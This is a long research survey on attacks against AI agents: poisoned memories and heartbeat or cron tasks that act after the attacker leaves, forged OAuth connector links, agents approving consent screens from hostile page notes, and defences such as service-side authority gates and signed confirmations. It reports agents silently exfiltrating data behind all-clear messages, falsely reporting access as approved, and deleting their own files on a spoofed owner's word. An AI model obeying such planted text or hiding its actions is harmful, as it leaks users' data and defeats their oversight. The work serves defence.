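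The two rules with an average of 71 per cent each made two of the seven kinds of task impossible and left the other five almost untouched (five sevenths is about 71 per cent). An assistant that was somewhat worse at everything could have the same average, so the researchers also calculated the harmonic mean, 7 ÷ (1/*u*₁ + … + 1/*u*₇), where each *u* is the success rate on one kind of task. It falls to zero if any kind of task fails completely, as it did under both rules.

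Which rule interferes less with an agent's work depends on its job. An assistant that only sorts mail would lose little from the block on sending, but one that answers customers would lose its main function. The length limit was the weakest defence because an attacker can write a shorter instruction. It left Gemini's rate at 85 per cent with the list of notes.

The software labels every memory saved after the assistant has read email, and loading a labelled memory also labels the new session. A labelled session cannot send anything, so a planted instruction cannot make the assistant send out the user's data. A false memory could still change the assistant's advice, though. Marta's agent could tell her that Harlow has a new bank account, and she might then pay money into it herself.

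### Percentages of different things

The attackers had very different starting points, so these results, which range from 41.9 per cent for the agents in XSPI-Bench to 100 per cent for the Gemini email assistant, don't show which agents are more vulnerable. Gadgil and colleagues began with the rule already in a trusted file, whereas MemGhost had to get its text there with one email. In *MemHarmBench*, the user's own request helped get the rule into memory.

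The studies also define success differently. For Piet and colleagues, private data had to reach the attacker, while in *MemHarmBench* an unauthorised name or value in a document was enough. Only WhisperBench requires secrecy. Without that requirement, MiniMax-M2.5's foreground success rate would have been 85.7 per cent instead of 21.4.

Excluding cases can change a rate just as much. The *MemHarmBench* range of 59.38 to 76.39 per cent covers only agents that had stored the rule. Assuming unstored rules had no effect, the study's counts give a range of 49.5 to 62.5 per cent of all exposures, which is a fairer comparison with the 41.9 per cent from XSPI-Bench.

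Zhang and colleagues filtered their cases at an earlier stage. They drafted 200 cases, planted each memory directly in OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, and kept the 108 in which the memory changed the agent's behaviour. That is reasonable for a test of whether an email can deliver a memory. But if the other 92 would all have failed, a success rate of 87.5 per cent on the kept cases would fall to about 47 per cent across all 200.

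Results conflict even for the same kind of target. In XSPI-Bench, attempts to change an agent's preferences succeeded only 6.8 per cent of the time; the planted entry had to bias a choice for which the agent already had criteria. In MemHarmBench, agents that had stored a planted ranking rule put the attacker's option first in 53.0 per cent of cases. When Gadgil and colleagues added a rule to a behaviour file to recommend one credit card, GPT-5.5 recommended it in all ten trials, although another file contained an instruction to stay neutral between brands.

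## Actions that run after the attacker has gone

A false bank account for Harlow Joinery has no effect until Marta pays Harlow, perhaps once a month. If the stranger's text gets into the agent's schedule instead, the agent can act on it without a message from Marta, and she may never see the results. For example, a scheduled job could copy new invoices to the stranger every half hour. AgentForger's agent ran every five minutes.

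### Runs that nobody sees

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes two kinds of scheduled run in OpenClaw. Heartbeats run in the main session, where the user also chats with the agent. Cron jobs start at exact times and can run in a separate session, use a different model and deliver their results to another channel.

If nothing needs attention at a heartbeat, the agent replies with a fixed all-clear phrase, which OpenClaw doesn't pass on to the user. Few users would want 48 all-clear messages a day. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar marker for scheduled jobs in Hermes, another open-source agent. Hermes still saves the reply to a file, but the user won't see it there without opening the file. An agent that has just sent Marta's invoices to a stranger can also give the all-clear, and then her chat shows nothing.

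The attacker's text can also get in during a background run. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested the OpenClaw version of 24 January 2026 with Claude Haiku 4.5 in *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution*. During heartbeats, the agents browsed a copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where the researchers had planted false claims. One post recommended a software version with a known security flaw. The posts contained no commands, and the chat window showed neither the heartbeat prompt nor what the agent had read.

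When the user never asked the agent to save anything, none of the false claims reached long-term memory. The agent saved them in 26.7 per cent of cases after a casual request to jot down anything interesting from the day, and in 91.1 per cent after an explicit request to review the session and save useful findings. In a new session after the explicit request, it acted on the false claim in 75.6 per cent of cases, or 42.2 per cent if it could search the web. The user had asked for notes without knowing what the session contained. A fix proposed that February would remove all-clear turns from the session record, but heartbeats would still share a session with the user's chat.

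### What sets off the stored text

An ordinary request from the user can trigger the action, as when Marta asks the agent to pay the month's invoices and it uses the stranger's bank details for Harlow. She is at least there to read the reply, though she may have no reason to doubt it.

The agent's own loop can also bring back text that an attacker planted. A heartbeat wakes the agent, which reads its list of regular tasks, including the planted one. Nobody is watching, but the model still reads the task and could refuse it.

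A program outside the agent, such as the computer's scheduler or a newly opened terminal, can also start the action. If the agent has already written the attacker's command into a file that one of these programs runs, no model needs to read the command again, so even a much more cautious model would not stop it.

Heartbeats also depend on a timer, so the last two triggers overlap. The important difference is what the timer starts. In Nanobot, a small open-source agent similar to OpenClaw, the heartbeat wakes the same agent that wrote the task list. Hermes checks for due jobs every 60 seconds and starts a fresh agent for each one. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *After the Attacker Leaves* that the agent that created a Hermes job gets no chance to reread or revise it before it runs. The fresh agent's model could still refuse the job, but it has less information about where the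 job came from.

### Sleeper channels

Maloyan and Namiot call an attack a "sleeper channel" when untrusted text enters an agent through one surface, such as an email inbox or a group chat, and persists until it takes effect through another. The attacker does nothing in between. Their formal definition also allows the two surfaces to be the same.

One paper opens with an invented case in which a member of a Telegram group asks Alice's agent to install a skill that delivers the morning news. The skill works. Three weeks later, Alice emails the agent to ask for a tax summary. The agent answers her and also forwards the last fifty messages in her inbox to an address she has never seen.

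Maloyan and Namiot classify these attacks by where the text is stored when it takes effect and how far that effect is from the point of entry. The table gives examples, starting with ordinary prompt injection for comparison.

| Where the text is stored | Where it takes effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Current conversation | Same conversation | The agent obeys a web page while reading it |
| Long-term memory | Later session, same surface | A planted preference changes a later answer |
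| Long-term memory | Another channel | The agent saves a note from an email, and a later question from the owner leads it to send mail out |
| A skill the agent wrote | Another channel | A group-chat member has the agent write a skill, which the owner's private session later loads |
| A file | Another program | The agent follows a web guide and adds a line to a start-up file, which runs when the owner opens a terminal |
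| The schedule | Another program | A daily health check reports to the attacker's address |

The skill example works only if the owner has changed a default setting to let group-chat sessions write to the shared workspace.

The second axis is not fully ordered, because it also has a category for effects that reach other people, such as the owner's contacts. An effect can reach another person without leaving the agent's own process, or run in another program without contacting anyone, so neither is clearly "further" than the other. The first axis records only the last place the text was stored, so it doesn't show that the health-check attack uses memory before the schedule.

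### How a tip becomes the owner's command

OpenClaw reserves its scheduling tool for the owner, so a stranger who emails the agent cannot use that tool directly. In Maloyan and Namiot's health-check example, the owner unknowingly does it for them. The agent's memory system has summarised the stranger's email in a note that keeps the web address. When the owner later asks for the health check from that email, three things follow:

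1. The agent finds the note and calls the scheduling tool, entering the stranger's address as the destination for the results.
2. OpenClaw treats the call as the owner's and saves the job.
3. The scheduler runs the job every day and sends the results to the stranger.

The attacker's address is only text in a note until step 1, when the agent copies it into the job. It then becomes part of a call that OpenClaw attributes to the owner, and the scheduling code accepts any web address as a destination. The owner may see that the agent used the scheduling tool, but OpenClaw does not show that the address came from a stranger. Hardy's compiler failed in a similar way when it used its own authority to write to a file that a user had named.

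OpenClaw marks outside text as untrusted and adds a warning when it shows that text to the model, but no later part of the software checks these marks before saving a job or sending a message.

Maloyan and Namiot call the attack owner-triggered because the owner's request makes the agent retrieve the note. That describes how the job begins, but the timer starts every later run. Deleting the email and the note would not stop the job, because it has its own copy of the address.

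The paper shows that these code paths exist in the OpenClaw version of 27 April 2026. It does not measure how often the whole attack succeeds on a running system. The attack also needs scheduling and outbound network access, which go beyond the paper's baseline configuration.

In a small test, the researchers gave a single unnamed model the stored note, OpenClaw's warning and the owner's request. The model produced a valid job with the attacker's address in 19 of 20 trials, and in 7 of 10 trials of a two-stage version. The warning failed to protect this model, but the main test supplied the note directly, so it does not show how often an email would lead to such a note being stored. The researchers propose a gate that checks the origin of everything behind an action before the action runs. They report no fix, and OpenClaw's maintainers had already declined a proposal for similar defences.

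### Does a planted task fade?

Xu and colleagues measured the effects of attacks over several runs. Their benchmark, CarryoverBench, has 101 attacks set in everyday work such as email, banking and travel booking. In 30 of them, the attacker uses hostile text to try to get the agent to add a task to its heartbeat file, and in 36 the target is the memory file. The other 35 are ordinary injections that take effect at once.

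The agent, Nanobot, read the hostile text only once. The researchers then ran five more rounds, each in a new session. They sent only the standard wake-up prompt in the heartbeat cases and an ordinary request on a related subject in the memory cases. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of cases.

| Model | Heartbeat: planted, of 30 | Ran in round 1 | Ran in round 5 | Memory: planted, of 36 | Acted on in round 1 | Acted on in round 5 |
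|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 17 | 15 | 17 | 11 | 13 |
| GLM-5 | 12 | 11 | 10 | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 28 | 23 | 21 | 24 | 16 | 15 |

The models differed greatly in how often they stored the attacker's task, but once a task was in the heartbeat file, it usually ran. Across the five models, 55 of the 62 planted heartbeat tasks ran in the first round and 50 in the fifth. For planted memories, the figures were 40 of 61 in the first round and 41 of 61 in the fifth. GPT-5.4 had only one planted heartbeat task, which ran in every round except the fourth.

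Xu and colleagues conclude that planted text does not fade over five rounds, and the heartbeat figures fall only slightly. But the design left little room for change. The files stayed the same and each session began without chat history, so the model received almost the same input each time. The researchers also set the models to vary their output as little as possible. At Nanobot's default interval, five heartbeats cover only two and a half hours. The memory cases repeated one relevant request, so the researchers treat those rates as an upper bound for normal use.

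Nanobot's wake-up prompt helped the attacker. It has the agent carry out each scheduled task exactly as written and treat saved memories as standing instructions, in both cases without asking for confirmation. A model that carries out a planted task is therefore following the developers' instructions.

GLM-5 resisted the planted memories better than most because it tended to request confirmation before sending anything to an address that looked external, and it skipped the call if no confirmation came. This resistance did not come from recognising the memories as suspicious.

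The researchers also told the agents that they could inspect both files and remove suspicious entries, but none of the three models tested removed or changed any entry. Labelling the files as untrusted reduced the number of attacks that were stored, but rarely stopped an attack once it was stored. With Qwen3, for example, about 90 per cent of planted heartbeat tasks ran at least once, with or without the label.

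The memory attacks succeeded less often on Hermes with all four models tested. The success rate fell from 52.8 to 27.8 per cent with Qwen3 and from 8.3 to 2.8 per cent with GPT-5.4. Hermes' built-in scanner did not cause the drop, since it matched none of the 89 attack files. The researchers did not test Hermes' scheduled jobs, which would have required different attack text, so all the heartbeat results come from Nanobot.

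### State that survives a restart

Restarting an agent clears its current conversation but leaves its files in place. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (Niu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) includes this behaviour in a benchmark of 406 tasks, 60 of which concern lasting state.

Twenty of these tasks use a restart. In the first conversation, the user asks the agent to process outside material, such as a project's instructions, with a hidden directive to include secrets in later output. The agent saves a summary to memory. The researchers then restart the Gateway and ask for a routine configuration review to see whether the agent now displays passwords.

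In another ten tasks, the attacker's text is written directly into the memory file. Ten more tamper with the Gateway's configuration, for example by letting commands run without approval. Some of these add a recurring job that copies the user's files to an outside destination. The remaining twenty contain no instructions from an attacker. The user asks the agent to save what it found while debugging, and passwords it saved appear in a later conversation.

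The researchers tested OpenClaw 2026.3.12, NemoClaw 2026.3.11, which separates some processes from each other, and SeClaw 0.1.0, a variant with more security controls. These are the attack success rates for all 60 tasks:

| Model | OpenClaw | NemoClaw | SeClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 78.3% | 80.0% | 41.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.7% | 71.7% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60.0% | 56.7% | 61.7% |
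| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.3% | 40.0% | 61.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.0% | 18.3% | 31.7% |

A third of the tasks involve no forged instruction, so these figures do not measure forgery alone. They show that the same security controls can help one model and not another. GPT-5.4's rate was less than half as high on SeClaw as on OpenClaw, while Claude Opus 4.6's was three times as high. Niu and colleagues attribute a smaller rise for Gemini 3.1 Pro to SeClaw's structured tool calls, because the model filled their required fields with real passwords. SeClaw's memory checks and rollback feature reduced success on the memory tasks by only about one percentage point, averaged over the five models.

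The study also gives each task a security score of 1 − 0.4*P* − 0.6*B*, where *P* is 1 if the planted state persisted and *B* is 1 if it changed the agent's behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 on NemoClaw averaged 0.93, although 11 of its 60 tasks counted as successful attacks. Eleven cases of persistence alone would give about the same average (1 − 0.4 × 11/60 ≈ 0.93), which suggests that Claude mostly kept the planted text without acting on it. GPT-5.4 on OpenClaw averaged 0.39, which persistence alone cannot explain because it can lower the score only to 0.6.

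### Files passed from one skill to another

Ordinary work files can also carry an attack between sessions. *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition* (October 2026) contains 270 such cases, including the tampered customer summary that led an agent to upload an extra copy. In each case, one skill helps the agent produce a file or database, and another skill uses it in a later session. The researchers kept the workspace but started the second session with no conversation history.

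They tested seven models in Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and Claude Code. Attacks achieved their goal in 46.7 per cent of cases with Claude Haiku 4.5, the lowest rate, and in 77.4 per cent with GPT-5.3-Codex, the highest. Some attacks succeeded without following the planned route, for instance by doing their damage during the first session. Attacks succeeded by the planned route, in which the saved file carried them into the second session, in 35.6 to 61.1 per cent of cases, depending on the model.

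The agent completed both the user's task and the attacker's in 53.0 per cent of all 1,890 runs. As in *MemHarmBench*, completing the user's task was therefore not a sign that a run was safe.

False information carried over between sessions in 61.0 per cent of runs, compared with 49.5 per cent for commands. In one example, a skill makes the agent record a software fault as resolved because a workaround exists, and a later session produces a customer FAQ that lists the fault as fixed. XSPI-Bench also found that false facts were the most effective thing to plant.

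However, the attacker is only partly gone in this study, because the attacker wrote both skills and the second, still installed, directs the agent to use the planted material. The study didn't test a benign second skill, which would probably give lower rates. The agents also ran without manual approvals, and GPT-5.4, one of the models tested, judged the results.

The researchers then tried giving the agent a note listing which skills had shaped a file, with a reminder that nothing in the file could extend the user's permission. With GPT-5.3-Codex, this lowered the attack success rate only from 77.4 to 73.3 per cent. Having a separate model review each outgoing operation before it ran lowered the rate to 25.9 per cent. Using both lowered it to 17.4 per cent, although the agent could still override the review.

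## Connectors, consent screens and approvals

A planted instruction to copy Marta's contracts to a stranger can succeed only if her agent has access to the contracts. It usually does, because Marta approved the access on a consent screen, perhaps months earlier. Connectors commonly get this access through OAuth, a standard that lets one application use a person's account at another without learning the password.

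### How a connector gets its access

Suppose Marta connects her agent to the firm's file storage. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Future*, describe the usual exchange, which goes roughly like this:

1. The agent platform sends Marta's browser to the storage provider. The link names the application that wants access, a return address for the answer, and a random value called "state", which the platform has tied to Marta's session.
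2. The provider shows a consent screen with the application's name and the scope, meaning the kinds of access it wants, such as reading files.
3. Marta approves, and the provider sends her browser to the return address with a code and the same state value.
4. The platform checks that the state value belongs to Marta's session. It then contacts the provider directly and exchanges the code for an access token.
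5. The platform stores the token under Marta's account.

Some platforms hand this work to a shared token manager, which records each connection as a combination of tool, agent and user. The agent keeps only an identifier for the connection, and the token manager supplies the token when the agent needs it.

The platform sends later requests straight to the provider with the stored token. These requests don't go through Marta's browser, so the provider doesn't show another consent screen, which is why the AgentForger link didn't trigger one. When the access token expires, the platform can use a second credential, a refresh token, to replace it without asking her to sign in. The security vendor Obsidian Security says most agent platforms store refresh tokens indefinitely.

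The scope limits what the agent can do, but not why it does it. If Marta has allowed it to read files, the provider cannot distinguish a search for her monthly report from one that a stranger's email caused.

Better token handling doesn't prevent forged delegated actions. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard, introduced by Anthropic in November 2024, for connecting AI applications to outside tools. Its *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires each server to accept only tokens issued for it, and recommends short-lived access tokens. Both measures hinder a thief who copies a token, but in a forged delegated action the agent presents the right token to the right server.

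### What several connectors allow together

Each consent screen describes one service. Suppose Marta lets her agent read mail and files and post messages in the firm's chat, which has a channel shared with outside contractors. With mail alone, the agent could receive a hostile email but could not send anything out. With files alone, it could open contracts, but no email could instruct it. With chat alone, it could post to the contractors but would have no contracts to post. With all three, a single email from a dishonest contractor can make it find a contract and post it in the shared channel. Each request Marta approved was reasonable, but no consent screen showed her that the three permissions together made this possible.

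*The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, a 2025 essay cited in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026), takes its name from the combination of private data, untrusted content and external communication. A mail connector that can read and send messages provides all three by itself. Adding connectors gives an attacker more data to take and more places to send it. An agent that can read and write in *n* services can carry information along *n*(*n* − 1) one-way routes between them, or two routes for two services and 20 for five.

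Hossen describes a test of such a route, published in 2025 by the browser company Brave. A user asked the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser to summarise a public web page. An attacker with no access to the user's mailbox had put instructions in a comment on the page. The assistant followed them by opening the mailbox, finding a one-time password and posting it where the attacker could see it.

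*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends limiting an agent's tools to the user's current task and separating them by sensitivity. Marta's agent would then have access only to mail while summarising invoices. But many people want an agent because it combines services. Security Point Break's *the app you forgot about is still reading your email* (2026) notes that Anthropic's Cowork connects Claude to a user's files, calendar, Slack and browser. If Marta asks her agent to check a contractor's email against the contract and post the result in chat, the task needs connectors for mail, files and chat.

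### Forging the connection itself

An attacker can also forge the connection itself, which the state value exists to prevent. Without it, an attacker can start connecting their own account, stop at step 3, and send the victim the return link containing the attacker's code. When the victim clicks the link, the platform receives a valid code in the victim's session and attaches the attacker's connection to the victim's platform account. This closely resembles the login CSRF attack on PayPal customers, in which victims put their data into an account the attacker controlled.

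ChatGPT once had this flaw in its plugins, an early kind of connector. Salt Security (2024) reports that its researchers could make a user's click install an attacker's plugin, and ChatGPT might then send that plugin anything the user wrote. According to SC Media, ChatGPT did not ask for confirmation. It did use a state value, but a Salt researcher told TechTarget that an attacker could have guessed it.

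Salt also found two flaws in the plugins themselves. PluginLab, a framework for building plugins, did not properly check who was requesting a code. An attacker could request a code in another user's name and, through the AskTheCode plugin, reach that user's GitHub account. Several other plugins did not validate the return address, so a link could send the victim's code to the attacker. Salt says OpenAI and the other companies fixed all the flaws, and that it found no evidence of real attacks. ChatGPT stopped accepting new plugin installations on 19 March 2024, according to a news report copied on Vulners.

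Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Demystifying the (In)Security of OAuth-based Account Linking in Connector Ecosystems* that the forgery can also run in the opposite direction. The attacker starts connecting a service from their own account on the agent platform, then sends the victim the link from step 1. When the victim completes the process, the platform stores the victim's token under the attacker's account, and the attacker's agent can then read the victim's files. If the victim has authorised the platform before, the provider may skip the consent screen, in which case one click is enough.

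A random state value does not always stop this attack. Some platforms run the OAuth exchange on a separate domain that does not check which platform user is present. The attacker's link carries the attacker's OAuth session into the victim's browser, so the state value matches that session. PKCE, another safeguard that MCP requires, checks that whoever exchanges the code also made the authorisation request. It does not stop the attack either, because both steps belong to the exchange that the attacker started. The platform has to check, on the domain where its users are signed in, that the same user began and finished the process.

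Luo and colleagues found 40 vendors vulnerable to this attack. Of the 27 Android apps in their results that linked outside accounts, 23 were vulnerable, including three that the team's automatic scanner missed. Amazon has fixed the flaw in Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running agents, and Microsoft has adopted countermeasures.

### When a service remembers an earlier consent

Many companies offer an MCP server that stands between AI applications and an existing service. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that such a server can become a confused deputy. The server identifies itself to the service in the same way whichever application is asking, and it lets new applications register themselves. An attack then takes five steps:

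1. The user approves the server once, and the service sets a cookie to remember the consent.
2. The attacker registers an application with the server and gives a return address that the attacker controls.
3. The attacker sends the user a link that starts the authorisation.
4. The service recognises the server, finds the cookie and skips the consent screen.
5. The server sends its own code to the attacker's return address, and the attacker exchanges it for a token.

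The user had agreed to give one application access through the server, and the server applied that consent to another application. The guidance therefore requires the server to show its own consent page for each application, listing the application's name, the access it requests and the return address.

Obsidian Security's *When MCP Meets OAuth* explains why that page is not enough by itself. The attacker can approve the request in their own browser, then send the link for the next stage to the victim, who never sees the page. Square's MCP server, which gives access to merchants' payment data, had this flaw. In Obsidian's demonstration, one click by a user who had previously authorised the server let the researchers call Square's services as that user.

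To prevent this, the server has to tie the state value to the browser in which someone approved the consent page. The MCP guidance also requires the server to set the cookie holding this value only after the approval, because an attacker could otherwise bypass the page. Obsidian describes how an attacker can get round this defence by using a company's vulnerable subdomain to put their own cookie in the victim's browser. The guidance now requires a special prefix on the cookie's name, which stops subdomains from setting it.

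Obsidian reported flaws in several companies' servers in July and August 2025, and says the companies fixed them in late September. One fix at Square restricted return addresses only for newly registered applications, so those registered earlier could still carry out the attack.

MCP deprecated self-registration in its July 2026 version, but servers that still support it remain exposed. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 119 live servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in every one, 325 in total. Flaws in self-registration affected 96.6 per cent of them. The team started from 2,428 such servers and kept only those that allowed self-registration and could be tested from outside, so the percentages may not hold for the rest. The paper says that many of the flaws could lead to leaks or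 account takeover.

### An agent that approves access by itself

All these attacks avoid the consent screen or show it to the wrong person. When an agent operates the user's browser, an attacker may instead be able to have the agent click the approve button on the consent screen. Hossen's *The Agent Clicks Approve* (October 2026) measured how often this works.

The experiment used Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 with browser-use, an open-source framework that gives a model the text of each page and carries out its clicks. In one scenario, the user asked the agent to read a page about a billing export and summarise the next steps. A two-sentence note on the page presented an access review as a required first step. The review link led to a consent page on another site, where a third-party application requested access to the user's workspace.

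The other scenario involved a webhook, a web address to which a service sends an account's events as they happen. The user asked the agent to complete any pending setup tasks in a guide. A note in the guide supplied an outside address to register, which would then receive the account's billing events.

Hossen ran both scenarios with and without the authority envelope gate, a check at the service. The table shows how many runs ended in a completed grant or registration.

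| What the agent faced | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| A hostile note | 73 of 73 | 0 of 70 |
| The same task with a harmless note | 0 of 19 | 0 of 73 |
| A task that named the action | 19 of 19 | 73 of 73 |

The 73 successful attacks consisted of 53 access grants and 20 webhooks. In all 53 grants, the consent page displayed an access code containing the word "privileged". In ten of them, the page also included an instruction to review the request before approving, but the attacks still succeeded.

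In the 92 runs with a harmless note, the agent never sent a request. This comparison is weaker for the consent scenario because the harmless page had no link to the access review. The 20 webhook runs are better evidence because the guide kept its link to the settings page and the agent still registered nothing.

The perfect attack rate also depended on a direct note in the main text of the page. In side experiments on another version of the consent pages, GPT-5.4 approved the request in 4 of 10 runs. With a vaguer note in small print, Haiku's approvals fell from 10 of 10 runs to 4, and GPT-5.4's fell to zero.

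### A written policy and a check at the service

Hossen then added a policy to Haiku's prompt under which only the user's task could authorise access and the text of web pages could not extend that permission. Haiku still approved the attacker's request in 7 of 10 runs. With so few runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from about 35 to 93 per cent. One of ten authorised approvals also did not go through, possibly because of the policy.

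The same policy looked much stronger on the other version of the pages, where only 1 of 10 attacks succeeded. Those pages used standard consent vocabulary, and their code marked the hostile note as untrusted, which a real attacker would not do. A developer who tested the policy only on such pages would have trusted it far too much.

The gate applies the same rule at the service, where the model's judgement no longer matters. It relies on an authority envelope, *E*, which is the exact set of grants or targets that the user's task authorises and is fixed before the agent starts. A request, *r*, consists of an application, an account and a scope if it is for access, or an address if it is to register a webhook. The service completes the request only if *r* is in *E*. When a user asks for a summary, the task authorises no grants, so *E* is empty and the service rejects every request for access.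 If the user's task includes a webhook address, *E* contains that address and no other.

The agents followed the hostile note as readily with the gate in place as without it. They sent the request in all 70 attack runs, often more than once, and the service rejected all 103 requests. It also let all 73 authorised runs complete.

A near-miss test checked whether the gate's comparison was precise enough. The user authorised the application for an account called Billing Workspace Archive, but the page requested access to Billing Workspace. Haiku submitted the approval for the wrong account in 5 of 5 runs, and the gate rejected it each time. A gate that compared only the application's name would have allowed it. GPT-5.5 submitted nothing in 8 runs, and its answers noted that the accounts did not match. Yet it had approved access in all 8 ungated consent attacks, where the user's task named no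 account. It seems to have checked the page against the task when the task named an account, and otherwise accepted what the page supplied.

### What the gate still needs

The set-up partly guaranteed the 70 rejections. Every attack task had an empty envelope, and the guarded page offered the only route to the action, so no attack could have completed. The result still shows that the agents kept trying, and that a service can stop them without changing the model or its prompt.

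Hossen also wrote the envelopes, directly in some runs and in others through a program that recognised two exact forms of task. A real user might ask the agent to "sort out the export access", and another component would have to turn that into a list of permitted grants. Errors in that list would block actions the user wanted or allow ones the user did not. A real envelope would also have to name the scope. The test gate accepted whatever scope the server held for the pending request, but in ordinary OAuth the application chooses which scope to request, so an attacker could ask for more than the user intended.

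Everything ran on a local server with no login, and the server could identify the session as controlled by an agent. An ordinary website can identify only the user's session, so it would need a way to recognise the agent and receive the envelope through a channel that web pages cannot influence. A company that runs agents on its own applications could arrange both more easily than an outside service.

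*Access Controlled Website Interaction for Agentic AI with Delegated Critical Tasks* (Kim and Kim, 2026) proposes a way for a website to recognise an agent. The user asks a separate authorisation service to create a temporary key for the agent. When the agent logs in, the website sends it a random number, and the agent returns a keyed hash to prove that it holds the key. The website then rejects requests outside the access the user has configured. In the paper's example, a low-trust agent gets a five-minute session and a high-trust agent gets two hours. These limits depend on the agent's trust level, not its current task, so a forged request within them would still succeed. To block such a request, the website would also need to know what the current task allows.

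### What does an approval prove?

In Hossen's attack runs, an approval on a consent screen showed only that somebody or something had pressed the button in the account holder's session. It did not show that the account holder had seen the request and accepted it, which is what an approval is supposed to show.

An approval setting has a similar weakness if the agent can change it. In AgentForger, the builder switched off approvals for outgoing mail, so the lack of approval requests afterwards was not evidence of what the victim wanted. Because loosening such a setting permits many later actions at once, I think a service should treat the change like a grant of access and require the same evidence that the user chose it.

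An agent may influence a decision even when a person presses the button. In 49 of the 53 consent attacks that the gate stopped, the agent's final answer listed approving the access review as a next step for the user. In two others, it wrongly reported that the access had been approved. The agent never pointed out that the note's request was outside the task. A user who followed the advice would give the attacker the access that the gate had just blocked, though this would no longer be a forged delegated action, because the user would have approved the grant personally.

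The webhook answers were more reliable. The error page stated that the service could not add the address, and every final answer reported the failure. The consent error page stated only that the review could not be completed, which made a false report easier. Hossen recommends that the service report its decision directly to the user, since the agent's summary may repeat text from a hostile page.

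A person can also approve one thing while the software does another. Hossen cites work on coding agents in which the user approves a summary that differs from the command that runs, and on agent frameworks that attach a user's approval to a different operation. An approval is good evidence only if the service displays the actual application, account and scope, or the actual webhook address, and accepts the approval for no other request.

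It also needs evidence that a person gave the approval. Hossen's test service never asked for a password or a second confirmation, so the experiment does not show how well such a step would work. A code sent to Marta's inbox would be a poor choice because her agent can read it, as the Comet assistant read the one-time password. A code sent to her phone would be better if the agent has no access to the phone, but she might still type it in if her agent told her that approving the request was the next step.

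## Checking whether the user asked for the action

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential can get an agent into a system without establishing which actions the user authorised. Websites have long had a version of this problem, and they defend against it by checking for indirect evidence that the user wanted a request, such as which page sent it. That evidence is weaker when an agent sends the request, but some of these defences are still worth having.

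### What the web defences stop

An Origin check works best at a local control port. OpenClaw's Gateway can check every connection and refuse those from a page that has a stolen token or a page that guesses passwords. The check doesn't stop the Copilot and AgentForger attacks, because the assistant's own page sent the prompts from those links.

A secret token does not stop a forged request when the genuine page submits the attacker's text, as in AgentForger, or when the agent submits the genuine form, as in Hossen's experiments. It still helps when a hostile page tries to write to an assistant's memory directly. The OAuth state value is one such token, and it stops forged connections if the platform ties it to the signed-in user.

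Whether the browser sends a SameSite cookie depends on how the user reaches the site. The Lax setting withholds the cookie when a hidden form on another site sends the request, but not when the user follows an ordinary link, which is how forged prompts arrive. The Strict setting withholds it in both cases. But if the assistant's page still loads without the cookie, its script then sends the prompt from the assistant's own site, and the browser attaches the cookie to that request. Connectors use stored tokens instead of browser cookies, so SameSite does not affect them.

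Asking the user to log in again carries over better to agents, because hostile text cannot supply a password. But the login screen may not show the user what they are about to authorise.

Some researchers have tried to extend the same-origin policy to agents, as Trail of Bits proposed. Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SPIDES*, tested one such defence, SOPGuard, which requires approval when an agent carries data from one site to another. They built 28 linked websites and, as a worst case, let the attacker choose the model's output whenever it had read untrusted text. Between 53.2 and 73.2 per cent of attacks still succeeded, depending on the model. SOPGuard missed attacks that stayed within one site, such as posting private account details in a public comment there. Blocking all movement between sites would be impractical, since 22 of the 56 ordinary tasks required such movement.

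### Rules for links, settings and confirmations

The disclosed attacks suggest three design rules. The simplest is that an assistant should never automatically submit text from a link. It can put the text in the input box and wait for the user to send it.

Text that an agent is carrying out should also be unable to change approval settings or schedules, which the user would change on a separate screen. Maloyan and Namiot apply the same idea to skills by giving each one a signed list of the kinds of action it may attempt. Editing that list is itself a restricted action, so a skill that rewrites itself cannot widen its own permissions unnoticed.

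Finally, a confirmation should show the exact target and be sent through a channel the agent cannot write to. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) describes a test in which a stranger changed their Discord display name to match the owner's. The agent believed the name, deleted its own memory and configuration files, and reassigned administrative access. A "yes" typed in that channel would not have shown that the owner had approved these actions.

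Their model for a better confirmation comes from European payment rules, which tie each payment code to the amount and payee that the payer sees. If either changes, the code stops working. They built a test system, ASU, that does this for any agent action:

1. The agent sends its proposed action to a gateway on a separate machine.
2. The gateway stores the action in a standard form and computes a hash of it.
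3. The user's phone shows a card that the gateway has generated from the stored action, with every recipient in the title. The agent's own explanation appears in a box marked as untrusted.
4. The user approves with a passkey, a signing key on the phone, which signs a value that includes the hash.
5. The gateway carries out the stored action once and rejects any altered version from the agent.

Kodathala and colleagues asked 15 language models to act as approvers. In one test, an agent emailed a report to the user's boss and secretly copied in an outsider. All 15 models approved the email when they saw only the agent's description, but refused it when they saw the card. Across 23 attacks, the models refused 30 per cent when they saw the description and 98 per cent when they saw the card. They also refused 16 per cent of harmless requests shown on cards, a figure that falls to about 2 per cent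 without the refusals caused by placeholder text in the test material.

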